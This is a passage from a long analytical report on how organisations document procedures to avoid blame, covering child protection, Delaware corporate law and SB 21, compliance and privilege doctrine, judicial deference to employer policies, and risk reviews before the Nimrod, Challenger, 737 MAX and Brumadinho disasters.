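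Later reviews found many of the same problems. Josh MacAlister's 2021–22 independent review of children's social care reported that social workers who worked directly with families spent less than a third of their time with them. Travel, court cases and staff shortages also take up time, so this does not show that Munro's reforms failed.

In 2022 a national panel reviewed the murders of two young children, Arthur Labinjo-Hughes and Star Hobson. It criticized weak information sharing and a lack of critical thinking. As in earlier cases, the deaths led to a call for new national practice standards, but the panel also asked for more expertise, in the form of specialist teams.

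### What the rules are good for

Child protection shows why a service may need protocols even if nobody there fears blame. The state can take a child from its parents, which gives social workers great power over people who often have little money or education. Parents and courts can check a decision against a written procedure. The procedure also makes it harder for a social worker to treat two similar families differently because one is more polite.

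Required steps also catch omissions. Laming found 12 occasions on which services could have intervened to save Victoria Climbié. Speaking to a child alone takes no unusual skill, but a busy or intimidated social worker may leave it out, and a blank box on a form helps her or her supervisor notice the omission. Munro kept the rules on sharing information for a similar reason, since doctors, teachers, police officers and social workers may each know one worrying fact about a family.

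Protocols also benefit inexperienced staff. Farrow reports that nearly 40 percent of police officers in England and Wales have under five years' experience, up from 12 percent in 2014–15. A force with so many new officers has a legitimate reason to write down more of what it expects of them.

A rule is easiest to defend when it requires a step that is nearly always a mistake to leave out, such as seeing the child or informing the police. Rules are less suitable for deciding how to help a particular mother stop drinking, because the right answer depends on facts about her that nobody could have put on a form. Many of Munro's objections concern rules for decisions of this second kind.

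### Finding the motive

Documents can show when a department introduced a rule, which inquiry it cited and what alternatives it considered. They are much weaker evidence of motive, because a minister who wants protection from blame will give the same public reason as one who wants to save children. Timing is ambiguous too, since a new rule soon after a scandal may be meant to protect officials or to fix a real gap that the scandal exposed.

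Interviews are closer to the people involved, but those people have reasons to describe events in a certain way. Farrow spent time with the officers of one police force, which she gave the pseudonym Stonecastle. She found that calling someone else "risk averse" was useful to both managers and officers. Managers who said it of their officers placed the burden of managing risk on them, and officers who said it of the force implied that they had no choice. She argues that much of what both call risk aversion is blame avoidance. She also cautions that claims about a "blame culture" in policing come mainly from police officers and people close to them. A study of one force cannot show how common the behaviour is, but watching people at work lets a researcher compare what they say with what they do.

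Hinterleitner and Sager explain why protective arrangements are especially hard to study. If an arrangement works, no scandal follows, so researchers have nothing to observe. And an official who hides behind a complicated structure may have found it already in place rather than created it.

One suggested way to study protective arrangements is to compare policy areas where blame is more or less likely, and see whether the riskier ones have more of them. Another is to start from an existing arrangement and work backwards through the decisions that created it. In *Policy failures, blame games and changes to policy practice*, Hinterleitner used a related method to trace how a political row in Switzerland affected the way officials applied policy day to day. Press reports about an expensive therapy programme for a young offender had set off the row.

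To hold the stakes fixed, as in the test proposed for intelligence analysts, researchers could compare English councils that had a heavily publicized child death with councils that had a similar death and little publicity. If the first group added many more child protection forms and deadlines, publicity would be the likely cause, since both groups had the same reason to learn from a death. Internal drafts could then show whether officials had discussed how the new forms would help children or how they would look to the next inquiry.

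## Legal rules that reward a documented process, and rules that punish one

An English council that adds a form can only guess how the next inquiry will treat it, but company directors, pension trustees and government agencies in the United States can look up how courts have treated records like theirs. Under some rules, a record of careful procedure protects the people who kept it almost completely, while under others it can be the main evidence against them.

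### Directors and the record of a decision

Under the business judgment rule, judges do not second-guess the decisions of directors who had no personal stake, informed themselves and acted rationally. They ask whether the board decided in a reasonable way, as RAM LLP's *Delaware's Business Judgment Rule* explains. Delaware's courts matter most because most large American companies are incorporated there.

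In the leading case, *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union failed this test even though they had sold the company for far more than its market price. In September 1980 Jerome Van Gorkom, who ran the company, told the board that he had found a buyer at $55 a share, when the shares traded at about $38. According to *Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business Judgment Rule*, a law review comment, the directors approved the sale after a two-hour meeting, relying solely on Van Gorkom's description of it. They had no study of the company's value and had not read the merger agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court held them personally liable for gross negligence. The law professor Stephen Bainbridge, whose overview appears in Delaware Litigation's *Smith v. Van Gorkom Revisited* (2008), thinks it was arguably the most important corporate law decision of the twentieth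 century.

The court said the law did not require an outside valuation, but boards began routinely buying fairness opinions, in which an investment bank states that a price is fair. The bank often earns part of its fee only if the deal goes through. Like a consultant's report that a manager commissions after making a decision, a fairness opinion shows that someone sought advice, but not that they considered it.

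In 1986 Delaware's legislature reduced the threat by letting companies adopt a charter provision that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Stockholders who sue over a bad decision therefore often have to show bad faith.

Disney hired Michael Ovitz as its president, and he left after 14 months with about $130 million in severance. In the litigation that followed, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the directors in 2006, although their process fell short of best practice. The court said that the compensation committee would ideally have had a spreadsheet, prepared with an expert's help, showing what Ovitz would receive in each foreseeable situation, and would have attached it to the minutes. Nobody could then have disputed what the members knew, which the directors instead had to establish in a 37-day trial.

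The court's spreadsheet is close to a structured analytic technique. Filling it in before agreeing to the contract would have shown the committee the cost of firing Ovitz early, but a committee that had already decided could have attached the same spreadsheet and gained the same protection. The business judgment rule rewards real deliberation when a court asks what the directors knew and when. But because the standard is only gross negligence, a board that meets for a reasonable time, hears from a banker and keeps minutes will usually pass even if every member had decided beforehand.

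### Oversight and the missing minutes

Directors can also be liable for problems they never looked into. The health care company Caremark paid about $250 million after an investigation into its payments to doctors who referred patients. In 1996 a Delaware judge, William Allen, approved a settlement of the stockholders' lawsuit. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about whether the company is obeying the law, and that only a sustained or systematic failure to do so would make them liable.

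Stockholders rarely won such cases until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Three people had died after eating listeria-contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries. The company had food safety procedures and government inspections, and managers had received reports of contamination. But the board had no food safety committee and no regular time for discussing the subject, and its minutes recorded no discussion of it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. It examined whether the board itself had overseen food safety, and the company's procedures below board level did not excuse the directors.

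The 2021 ruling on Boeing increased the legal risk to directors from missing records. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. Stockholders used their right to inspect company records and sued on the basis of what they found. According to Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021), the case depended on what the documents showed the board did and did not do, "or at least did not document doing". The judge reasoned that if Boeing had not produced a document that helped the directors, she could infer that none existed. This was a preliminary ruling, in which judges draw reasonable inferences in the stockholders' favour. The directors' insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle.

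At that stage of a lawsuit, a board that discussed safety for hours without taking minutes is therefore in the same position as one that never discussed it. *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) stresses the importance of documenting oversight in a form that a company can produce to stockholders. This advice would lead diligent boards to keep better records, but it would also lead negligent boards to make their records merely look better.

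A modest record of oversight can be enough to get a suit against directors dismissed. After hackers used SolarWinds software to break into government agencies and companies, stockholders claimed that the SolarWinds board had ignored cybersecurity. A committee had received one briefing on cybersecurity in February 2019, and the stockholders alleged that the full board had heard nothing about it before the attack became public in December 2020. A Delaware judge dismissed the case in 2022. He thought that the committees had done a poor job but had not acted in bad faith.

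### Delaware's safe harbor

A safe harbor is a legal rule that fully or partly protects a party that followed a specified procedure. Delaware added a strong one on 25 March 2025 with a law known as SB 21. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) reports that many saw the law as an attempt to keep companies that were considering leaving after recent court decisions.

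SB 21 mainly concerns conflicts of interest. For example, a stockholder who controls a company might have it buy another business he owns, at a price that suits him. In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that such a deal needed approval from both an independent committee and the other stockholders to be reviewed under the lenient business judgment rule. Otherwise the defendants generally had to prove that the deal, including its price, was entirely fair. Under SB 21, either approval is enough for most deals, and both are necessary only if the controlling stockholder is buying out everyone else. Cadwalader's *SB 21 Survives* explains that once a deal has the required approval, stockholders cannot get damages or have a court undo it.

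On 27 February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld SB 21 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* reports that the court rejected arguments that the law took away the Court of Chancery's constitutional power to grant equitable remedies and that it wrongly cancelled claims stockholders already had when it passed.

The safe harbor still requires some deliberation. The committee's members must have no interest in the deal, know the material facts, and act in good faith and without gross negligence. A post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance advises companies to use an informed committee, disinterested minority stockholders or both. But the law presumes that directors are disinterested if the board has found them independent under stock exchange rules, so part of the protection depends on the board's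 own paperwork. If the procedure qualifies, a court cannot award damages for a poor price.

SB 21 also limits stockholders' access to books and records, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21!* (2026). Stockholders can usually get formal documents such as minutes and board papers, but emails are now harder to get. If a company has no minutes, however, a court can order it to hand over the closest equivalent. Companies therefore now have more reason to keep formal minutes, and those minutes are more likely to be all that stockholders see.

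The change allows a test of companies' motives. If they used to ask minority stockholders to vote mainly because they valued the stockholders' judgment, they should keep asking when a committee's approval is enough. If they wanted only the legal protection, such votes should become rare.

### Pension trustees and environmental reviews

Federal law requires people who manage company pension plans to act prudently, and courts judge them by how they investigated an investment rather than by how it performed. In *Donovan v. Cunningham* (1983), a plan had bought shares from the company's chairman at a price taken from a professional appraisal that was more than a year old and whose forecasts no longer matched the company's results. The appeals court ruled against the trustees, writing that an independent appraisal "is not a magic wand". It is much harder for trustees to use a report to avoid blame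 when a court asks whether they checked its assumptions.

A careless trustee may still escape liability if the decision was a reasonable one. The tobacco company R.J. Reynolds sold its pension plan's shares in Nabisco, its former sister company, with almost no investigation, shortly before they rose sharply. An appeals court held in 2014 that the process had been inadequate, but that the company would owe nothing if it could prove that a prudent trustee would have made the same decision. The company proved this, and the case ended in 2017, some 15 years after it began. This is a kind of hybrid accountability, since employees win only if both the process and the decision fail. Even so, a proper file might have helped the company avoid most of the litigation.

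The National Environmental Policy Act is closer to pure process accountability. It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, but not to choose the least harmful option. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), opponents of a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State argued that the Forest Service needed a complete plan for reducing harm to mule deer and air quality. The Supreme Court disagreed, saying that the act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

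Judges have disagreed about how closely to check whether an agency was informed. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court considered whether the environmental review of an 88-mile railway in Utah should have examined the oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage. The review was more than 3,600 pages long. The Court ruled for the agency and told lower courts to defer substantially to agencies' choices about what to cover and in how much detail. It argued that intrusive review by courts had led agencies to write longer documents in the hope of surviving lawsuits.

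If the court is right about the motive, these reviews should become shorter. Strict review pushes an agency toward defensive paperwork, but lenient review lets it get by with a superficial study. An agency could cut pages written only to satisfy a judge, but it could also cut analysis that would have changed its decision. Page counts alone will not show which it cut more of.

### Credit for a compliance programme

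In US federal law, a company is generally guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if its policies forbid it. An effective compliance programme can reduce the punishment. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, the fine is a base amount times a multiplier that depends on the company's culpability score. The score starts at 5, and an effective programme lowers it by three points. With a base fine of $10 million and no other adjustments, this reduces the recommended range from $10–20 million to $4–8 million.

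Under the guidelines, failing to prevent the offence does not by itself make a programme ineffective, which guards against outcome bias. But the US Sentencing Commission counted only 11 reductions for an effective programme among the 4,946 organizations sentenced between 1992 and 2021. Most of those organizations had no programme, and companies with good ones may never reach sentencing, because prosecutors decline to charge them or settle.

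Prosecutors therefore matter more than judges here. Under Justice Department guidance, they should ask whether a programme is well designed, whether it has enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice or is only a "paper program". Prosecutors can question staff and see whether the company disciplined anyone, so they are better placed than most courts to detect an empty procedure. But they publish few of their reasons, so outsiders cannot easily check how well they do this.

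Under Britain's Bribery Act 2010, a commercial organization commits an offence if someone associated with it pays a bribe to benefit its business. The organization avoids conviction, however, if it proves that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent such bribery.

The first jury to consider the defence rejected it in 2018 and convicted Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about 30 employees. The firm had argued that a business of its size did not need elaborate rules. It had general policies on honesty and financial controls, and had itself reported the bribes to the police. The British rule offers a larger reward for procedure than the American one, but the company must persuade jurors who already know that its procedures failed that they were nonetheless adequate, which may be hard given the evidence on hindsight.

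### When following custom or knowing the risk does not help

Negligence law limits the protection Ben got in the herding example by making the same mistake as Ana. In March 1928 two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. With working radios, their captains would have heard storm warnings and taken shelter, but few tug owners supplied radios. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. Following custom is still evidence of reasonable care, but it is not a complete defence. Courts have usually been more willing to let doctors rely on what other doctors do.

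This rule discourages people from copying a procedure without asking whether it is good enough. But the jury decides that question after the accident, so a company that sincerely judged the usual precautions sufficient may also lose.

In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), Ford's own records counted against it. A Ford Pinto caught fire in 1972 after another car hit it from behind, killing the driver and severely burning a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and fixes would have cost a few dollars per car. An internal document recommended delaying fuel tank improvements to save $20.9 million. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. The judge cut this to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld the reduced award, reasoning that Ford had known of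 the danger and had weighed lives against profits.

Ford's documents hurt it because it had found a serious danger and not acted. A company that finds a danger and fixes it is unlikely to be hurt by the same tests. The case is harder when a company studies a small risk, reasonably decides that removing it would cost too much, and then has an accident. In an experiment published in 2000, the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors did not reward companies for doing such an analysis. Jurors tended to impose larger punitive awards on companies that had put a higher value on human life, perhaps because the figure gave them a starting point. Like the auditors in Reffett's experiment, a careful company may be penalized for having written down a risk.

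### Keeping reviews out of court

Companies would have less reason to avoid writing down risks if opponents in lawsuits could not obtain their internal reviews. American law gives only narrow protection. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, but the rule usually does not cover the investigation that led to the repairs.

Some courts have recognized a privilege for self-critical analysis. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court protected the minutes of a hospital's staff reviews, reasoning that doctors would not criticize each other frankly if a patient's lawyer could read their comments. Most states protect similar medical reviews by statute, and a 2005 federal law protects information that hospitals and doctors collect to report to patient safety organizations.

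Outside medicine, courts have been sceptical of a privilege for internal reviews. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of his ship's safety committee. The appeals court refused to recognize a privilege for companies' routine pre-accident safety reviews. It reasoned that companies would keep doing them anyway, to avoid accidents and lawsuits, but it offered no data for this factual claim about motives.

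Attorney-client privilege is broader, but it protects communications, not facts. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court protected employees' answers to a company lawyer's questions about illegal payments, but the government could still question the same employees. In a 2014 case about the contractor KBR, a federal appeals court protected an internal investigation because obtaining legal advice was one of its significant purposes. A company can therefore sometimes keep a review secret by having a lawyer direct it, even if the engineers' work is otherwise the same.

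Judges may decide whether a report stays confidential by looking at its purpose, whatever label lawyers put on it. After hackers stole data from the bank Capital One in 2019, its outside lawyers took over supervising a security firm that was already under contract to the bank. The firm's report went to the lawyers, but also to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing, because the bank had not shown that it would have looked any different without a lawsuit.

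Companies have responded by writing less. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed lawyers, insurers and investigators who deal with data breaches. They found that lawyers often tell investigators not to write a final report, or to leave out recommendations for improving security, because the document might hurt the company in court. The company then lacks a record that would help prevent the next breach. These interviews are direct evidence that concern about liability affects what organizations write down, although they cannot show how often this happens.

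### Whether judges look behind the paperwork

Individual cases can show a court rewarding a documented process or punishing one. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) studied federal employment discrimination lawsuits to find out how often judges accept a procedure at face value. They argued that organizations respond to vague laws by creating visible structures, such as grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies, and that these come to symbolize fair management, first to employers and later to judges.

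Their sample contained 1,024 district and appeals court opinions from 1965 to 1999, about one in fifty. Law students with at least 100 hours of training coded how judges treated 45 kinds of policy or practice. They recorded deference when a judge, without examining whether a policy was adequate, used it as evidence that the employer had not discriminated. This included cases where the judge called the policy adequate despite strong evidence in the opinion that it was not, or admitted that it was flawed and relied on it anyway.

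In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), a woman said her supervisor had harassed her. Her company's policy directed her to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the man she accused, and contained no promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these problems but still ruled for the employer, saying that "any reasonable policy will do".

By contrast, the court in *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986) examined the policy. The company said it had denied a woman a promotion because of its rule against employing relatives. The judge ruled in her favor, finding that the company had often ignored this rule for men whose wives worked there and had not mentioned it to her until she complained.

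Judicial deference appeared in 20 to 30 percent of district court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 percent by 1999. In appeals court opinions, it rose from none before 1980 to almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s. Judges deferred to almost twice as many policies as they examined and found adequate.

*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) tested whether deference was linked to who won, which the 2011 study had not done. It used the same opinions, so it extends the 2011 study but is not an independent check on it. The table converts its estimates into the chances of an employee who would otherwise have had an even chance of winning at least part of the case.

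| How the judge treated one of the employer's policies | Employee's chance of at least a partial win |
|---|---|
| Did not treat any policy as relevant | 50% |
| Deferred to it | 25% |
| Examined it and found it adequate | 23% |
| Examined it and found it inadequate | 99% |

An unexamined policy was associated with almost as much benefit for the employer as one that had been examined and approved. Deference also made more difference with liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees somewhat more. Calculating roughly from the published estimates, one instance of deference cut an employee's odds of winning by about 80 percent with a fairly liberal judge and by half with a fairly conservative one. Krieger and colleagues suggest that liberal judges may be more impressed by the outward signs of due process.

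However, a judge may decide for the employer on other grounds and mention the policy afterwards to support the ruling. Krieger and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out, but give two reasons why it cannot be the whole explanation. The link held after they took judges' politics into account, and even among opinions by the same judge. It was also as strong in 450 opinions on employers' requests to win without a trial, where judges may not draw inferences against the employee. They doubt judges would knowingly break this rule to disguise a decision they had already made.

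The second reason is weaker than it looks, since a judge can add a supporting argument without meaning to disguise anything. The last row of the table also suggests that opinions are partly written to fit their conclusions. A judge has more reason to examine the employer's policy, and explain what was wrong with it, when ruling for the employee. An experiment by Kaiser and colleagues (2013), described by Krieger and colleagues, gives better evidence about cause. White people and men thought a hypothetical organization treated minorities and women more fairly if it had diversity programmes, even when the facts showed that it had disadvantaged them. But the participants were not judges deciding a case.

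The coders also did not assess whether the judges ruled correctly, and some employers who benefited from deference had presumably not discriminated. The sample includes only disputes that reached a written opinion, and it ends in 1999, shortly after the Supreme Court gave employers a partial defence in harassment cases if they took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment. The proportion of opinions with deference could be quite different today.

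Whichever way the causation runs, employers and their lawyers can see the pattern in the opinions. Krieger and colleagues point out that when employers with ineffective policies win in ruling after ruling, other employers are encouraged to adopt such policies. They cite research in which binding goals and timetables increased the number of women and minority managers, while common measures such as diversity training did little. If judges treat both kinds of measure as equally good evidence of fairness, an employer who cares only about liability has no reason to choose the effective kind.

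## Formal risk reviews before major technological failures

Accident investigation reports are some of the best evidence of what a formal risk review does before a decision that ends in disaster, because investigators can question the engineers, compare drafts and find out who had read the file. Judges, by contrast, usually see a company's procedures through the papers that the two sides present.

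A risk review can fail in three ways. Reviewers may sincerely reach a false conclusion because their model of the hazard is wrong. They may identify the danger but be unable to stop the decision. Or they may write the review only to satisfy a requirement, without expecting it to change anything. Better tests would help with a wrong model, and veto power would help reviewers whom managers ignore, but neither helps if nobody reads the review.

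### The safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose an engineer claims that a fire in one compartment of an aircraft is very unlikely. She might argue that fuel cannot reach the compartment, that nothing in it gets hot enough to ignite fuel, and that an extinguisher would put out any fire. She then needs evidence for each point, such as leak records, temperature measurements and extinguisher tests. If evidence for any point is missing, someone has to fix the aircraft, restrict its use or openly accept the risk.

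Until 1974, British safety law mostly told companies which precautions to take, and regulators added rules after accidents. The Health and Safety at Work Act introduced general goals instead, according to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* from Britain's Military Aviation Authority. A 1965 law already required safety cases for nuclear sites. Regulations in 1992 required them from offshore oil operators, after Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1988 explosion that killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha platform. Cullen wanted operators to use the safety case to show themselves that their work was safe, and to keep discussing it with the regulator.

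A safety case requires more of a company than following a list of rules, because the company has to find its own hazards. But the safety case starts from the conclusion that the system is safe, and people can usually find some evidence for a conclusion they favour. Heuer designed analysis of competing hypotheses to keep analysts from choosing a conclusion first and then looking for evidence to support it.

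### The Nimrod: a file that few people had read

On 2 September 2006 a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct, in a part of the aircraft that had no fire suppression system.

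Regulations introduced in 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. The work took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to the Nimrod review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE left 40 percent of the hazards marked "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, was among them.

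At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression it had finished the task and did not say how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ, a defence technology company meant to act as independent adviser, signed off the work without reading BAE's reports. The ministry's team also accepted the work, and later rated hazard H73 "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Very few people at the Nimrods' base knew the safety case existed.

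Earlier warnings included fuel leaks on Nimrods in the 1970s and 1980s, a 1998 report that falling resources and growing demands threatened safety, and a burst duct on another Nimrod in November 2004. But the fleet had flown for 30 years, and the people involved assumed it was "safe anyway". They treated the safety case as paperwork, so it had little chance of changing any decision.

Haddon-Cave believes that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident. He made this judgment in hindsight, but anyone who opened the file in 2004, before the accident, could have seen the unfinished entries.

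The review criticized ten individuals as well as the three organizations. Eight of them had worked on the safety case, and the other two had led the ministry's logistics organization during a period of cuts. The signatures made it easier to hold people responsible, and a record of review gives signers little protection if an inquiry can show that they never read what they signed.

Haddon-Cave also listed a dozen general faults of military safety cases. Consultants made them long to justify their invoices, and auditors checked whether the process was complete but not whether the argument was sound. Cullen had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases several years earlier. Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable, but wanted the services to write short ones themselves and rename them "risk cases". The Military Aviation Authority has kept the old name, and says these documents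 too often only store evidence, with no argument connecting it to the claim of safety.

### Challenger: an objection overnight

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets.

Before the 1986 Challenger accident, NASA had a formal review to catch problems with the shuttle. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and managers passed the certification up through several levels to headquarters. Joseph Kilminster of Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, signed the company's certification on 9 January. Six days later, he and NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, signed an endorsement. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither document mentioned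 the O-rings, nor did several inches of other paper from the reviews.

NASA had known since 1982 that a seal failure could destroy the shuttle. After finding erosion in 1985, it placed a formal constraint on launches, which Mulloy waived six times in a row. The senior officials who approved the flight did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

The day before the launch, engineers at Thiokol heard that the temperature might fall to 18°F (−8°C). In a teleconference that evening, the company recommended against launching with seals colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall center, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy disputed the data.

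Thiokol's managers left the call for about half an hour. One of them told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers had no new results but gave more weight to earlier tests in which damaged seals had still held. Kilminster then returned to the call and recommended launching.

NASA's flight readiness review normally required Morton Thiokol, the booster contractor, to prove that the boosters were ready. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who objected to launching Challenger, felt that on the conference call the night before the launch they had to prove the boosters would fail. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, later agreed that the roles had switched.

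Before the Challenger launch, the engineers couldn't prove that cold endangered the seals, partly because people on the call compared two flights on which hot gas had passed a seal. One had launched at 53°F and the other at 75°F, so temperature seemed to make little difference. The Commission later included the flights without damage. The seals had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had no effect, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be well under 1 percent.

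The Commission blamed failures of communication and thought that senior officials would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different account in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, arguing that managers had not broken rules to keep to a schedule. For years, engineers and managers had examined each case of seal damage, accepted it through the proper procedure, and then treated similar damage as normal, a process she called the "normalization of deviance". In her account, a waiver was the official way to record an accepted risk.

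Some of the Commission's own evidence supports Vaughan. The Commission found that NASA had followed the review process "in a procedural sense". Mulloy testified that he did not tell the senior officials about the argument because the cold seals did not break a launch rule and his level had settled the matter. Marshall's director, William Lucas, said that the "reporting chain" did not require him to tell them either, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which ran its own inquiry in 1986, also doubted that communication was the main problem and blamed years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractors.

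Lucas told the Commission that he would have objected if he had known how many engineers opposed the launch, but he was speaking after the accident had killed seven people. If Vaughan is right, officials who were used to accepting such risks might have launched anyway after hearing the same inconclusive data. On both accounts, some engineers saw the danger in time, but the review gave them no way to stop the launch once their own managers had reversed the company's position.

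Mulloy, Hardy and Lucas all retired from NASA in 1986. Thiokol gave up $10 million in fees, and nobody faced criminal charges.

### The 737 MAX: four seconds to respond

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. On each flight, a new system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high.

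Aircraft makers classify each possible failure by how much harm it could do, and the class determines how rare the failure must be. The last column applies these limits to a fleet that flies a million hours a year.

| Class of failure | Highest acceptable frequency | In the example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Once in 100,000 flight hours | 10 times a year |
| Hazardous | Once in 10 million flight hours | Once in 10 years |
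| Catastrophic | Once in a billion flight hours | Once in 1,000 years |

Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". If Boeing had classed it as "catastrophic", regulators could not have accepted a design in which one failed sensor could trigger such an activation.

The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognize the problem and begin to correct it within about four seconds, which was in line with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without reproducing the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. Three crews experienced the failure in service, and each faced several warnings at once. Only one recovered, with the help of an extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit.

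Boeing had evidence against its assumption that pilots would respond quickly to an MCAS malfunction. In 2020, a House committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator test and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing also let MCAS move the stabilizer about four times as far as first planned without changing the system's hazard classification.

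The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. By then it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing, whose employees checked compliance on the agency's behalf. Some of these employees knew about the 2012 test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the FAA.

In the original assessment, many engineers relied in good faith on an incorrect standard assumption about pilots, but someone at Boeing had a result that should have made them question it.

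In another review, in December 2018, after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had already told pilots how to respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. A second MAX crashed three months later.

Boeing dismissed its chief executive and in 2021 agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. Prosecutors tried only one person, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him. Boeing's directors faced a shareholder lawsuit in which missing records counted against them.

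### Brumadinho: a certificate and three explanations

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding iron-ore waste collapsed at a mine near Brumadinho in Brazil, killing 270 people. The German inspection company TÜV SÜD had certified the dam as stable four months earlier. Brazilian rules required this certification even though the mine's owner, Vale, had stopped adding waste to the dam in 2016.

A dam's factor of safety is the strength that holds a slope in place divided by the load that could make it slide, so a slope at 1 is about to fail. For a Vale dam that later failed, TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of about 1.09 for a sudden loss of strength and accepted it as sufficient, although a commonly recommended minimum is 1.3. Vale received the firm's 126-page audit on 20 August 2018, according to Emerman's *English-Language Summary of the Last Safety Audit of the Failed Dam* (2019). BTW Media notes that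 the government's mining agency also classed the dam as low risk and that Vale's inspection entry that December reported no safety issue.

There is evidence for all three kinds of failure. Evidence for a wrong model comes from a panel of four engineers that Vale's lawyers commissioned. Their *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019) blamed several factors, including poor internal drainage and intense rain, and found "no apparent signs of distress prior to failure", as Claims Journal (2019) reports. World Mine Tailings Failures' *Brumadinho Engineering History* concludes that the analyses behind the dam's design and its 15 raises followed almost universal practice and consistently overstated its stability. A careful certifier might have made the same mistake, but even the ordinary calculation gave a result below the usual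 minimum.

Other evidence suggests that TÜV SÜD wrote the declaration because Vale needed one. Its employees wrote in internal emails that the dam was unlikely to pass, then changed how they certified it, according to a BBC investigation summarized by Fox News (2019). Its Brazilian subsidiary had reported drainage problems in March 2018, and its recommendations went largely unheeded, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*. TÜV SÜD denies the allegations. Its published response says that Vale received a comprehensive report with the declaration, which described the dam's condition at that time.

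Vale had also done its own review, which estimated the chance of a dam collapse, modelled the flood of waste and valued the damage in money. Brazil's labour inspectorate, the Auditoria Fiscal do Trabalho, devotes a chapter of its accident report to this review. Reuters reported in February 2019 that Vale had put the chance of a collapse at 1 in 5,000 a year, twice its own limit, and expected it to kill more than 100 people. The mine's offices and canteen remained below the dam.

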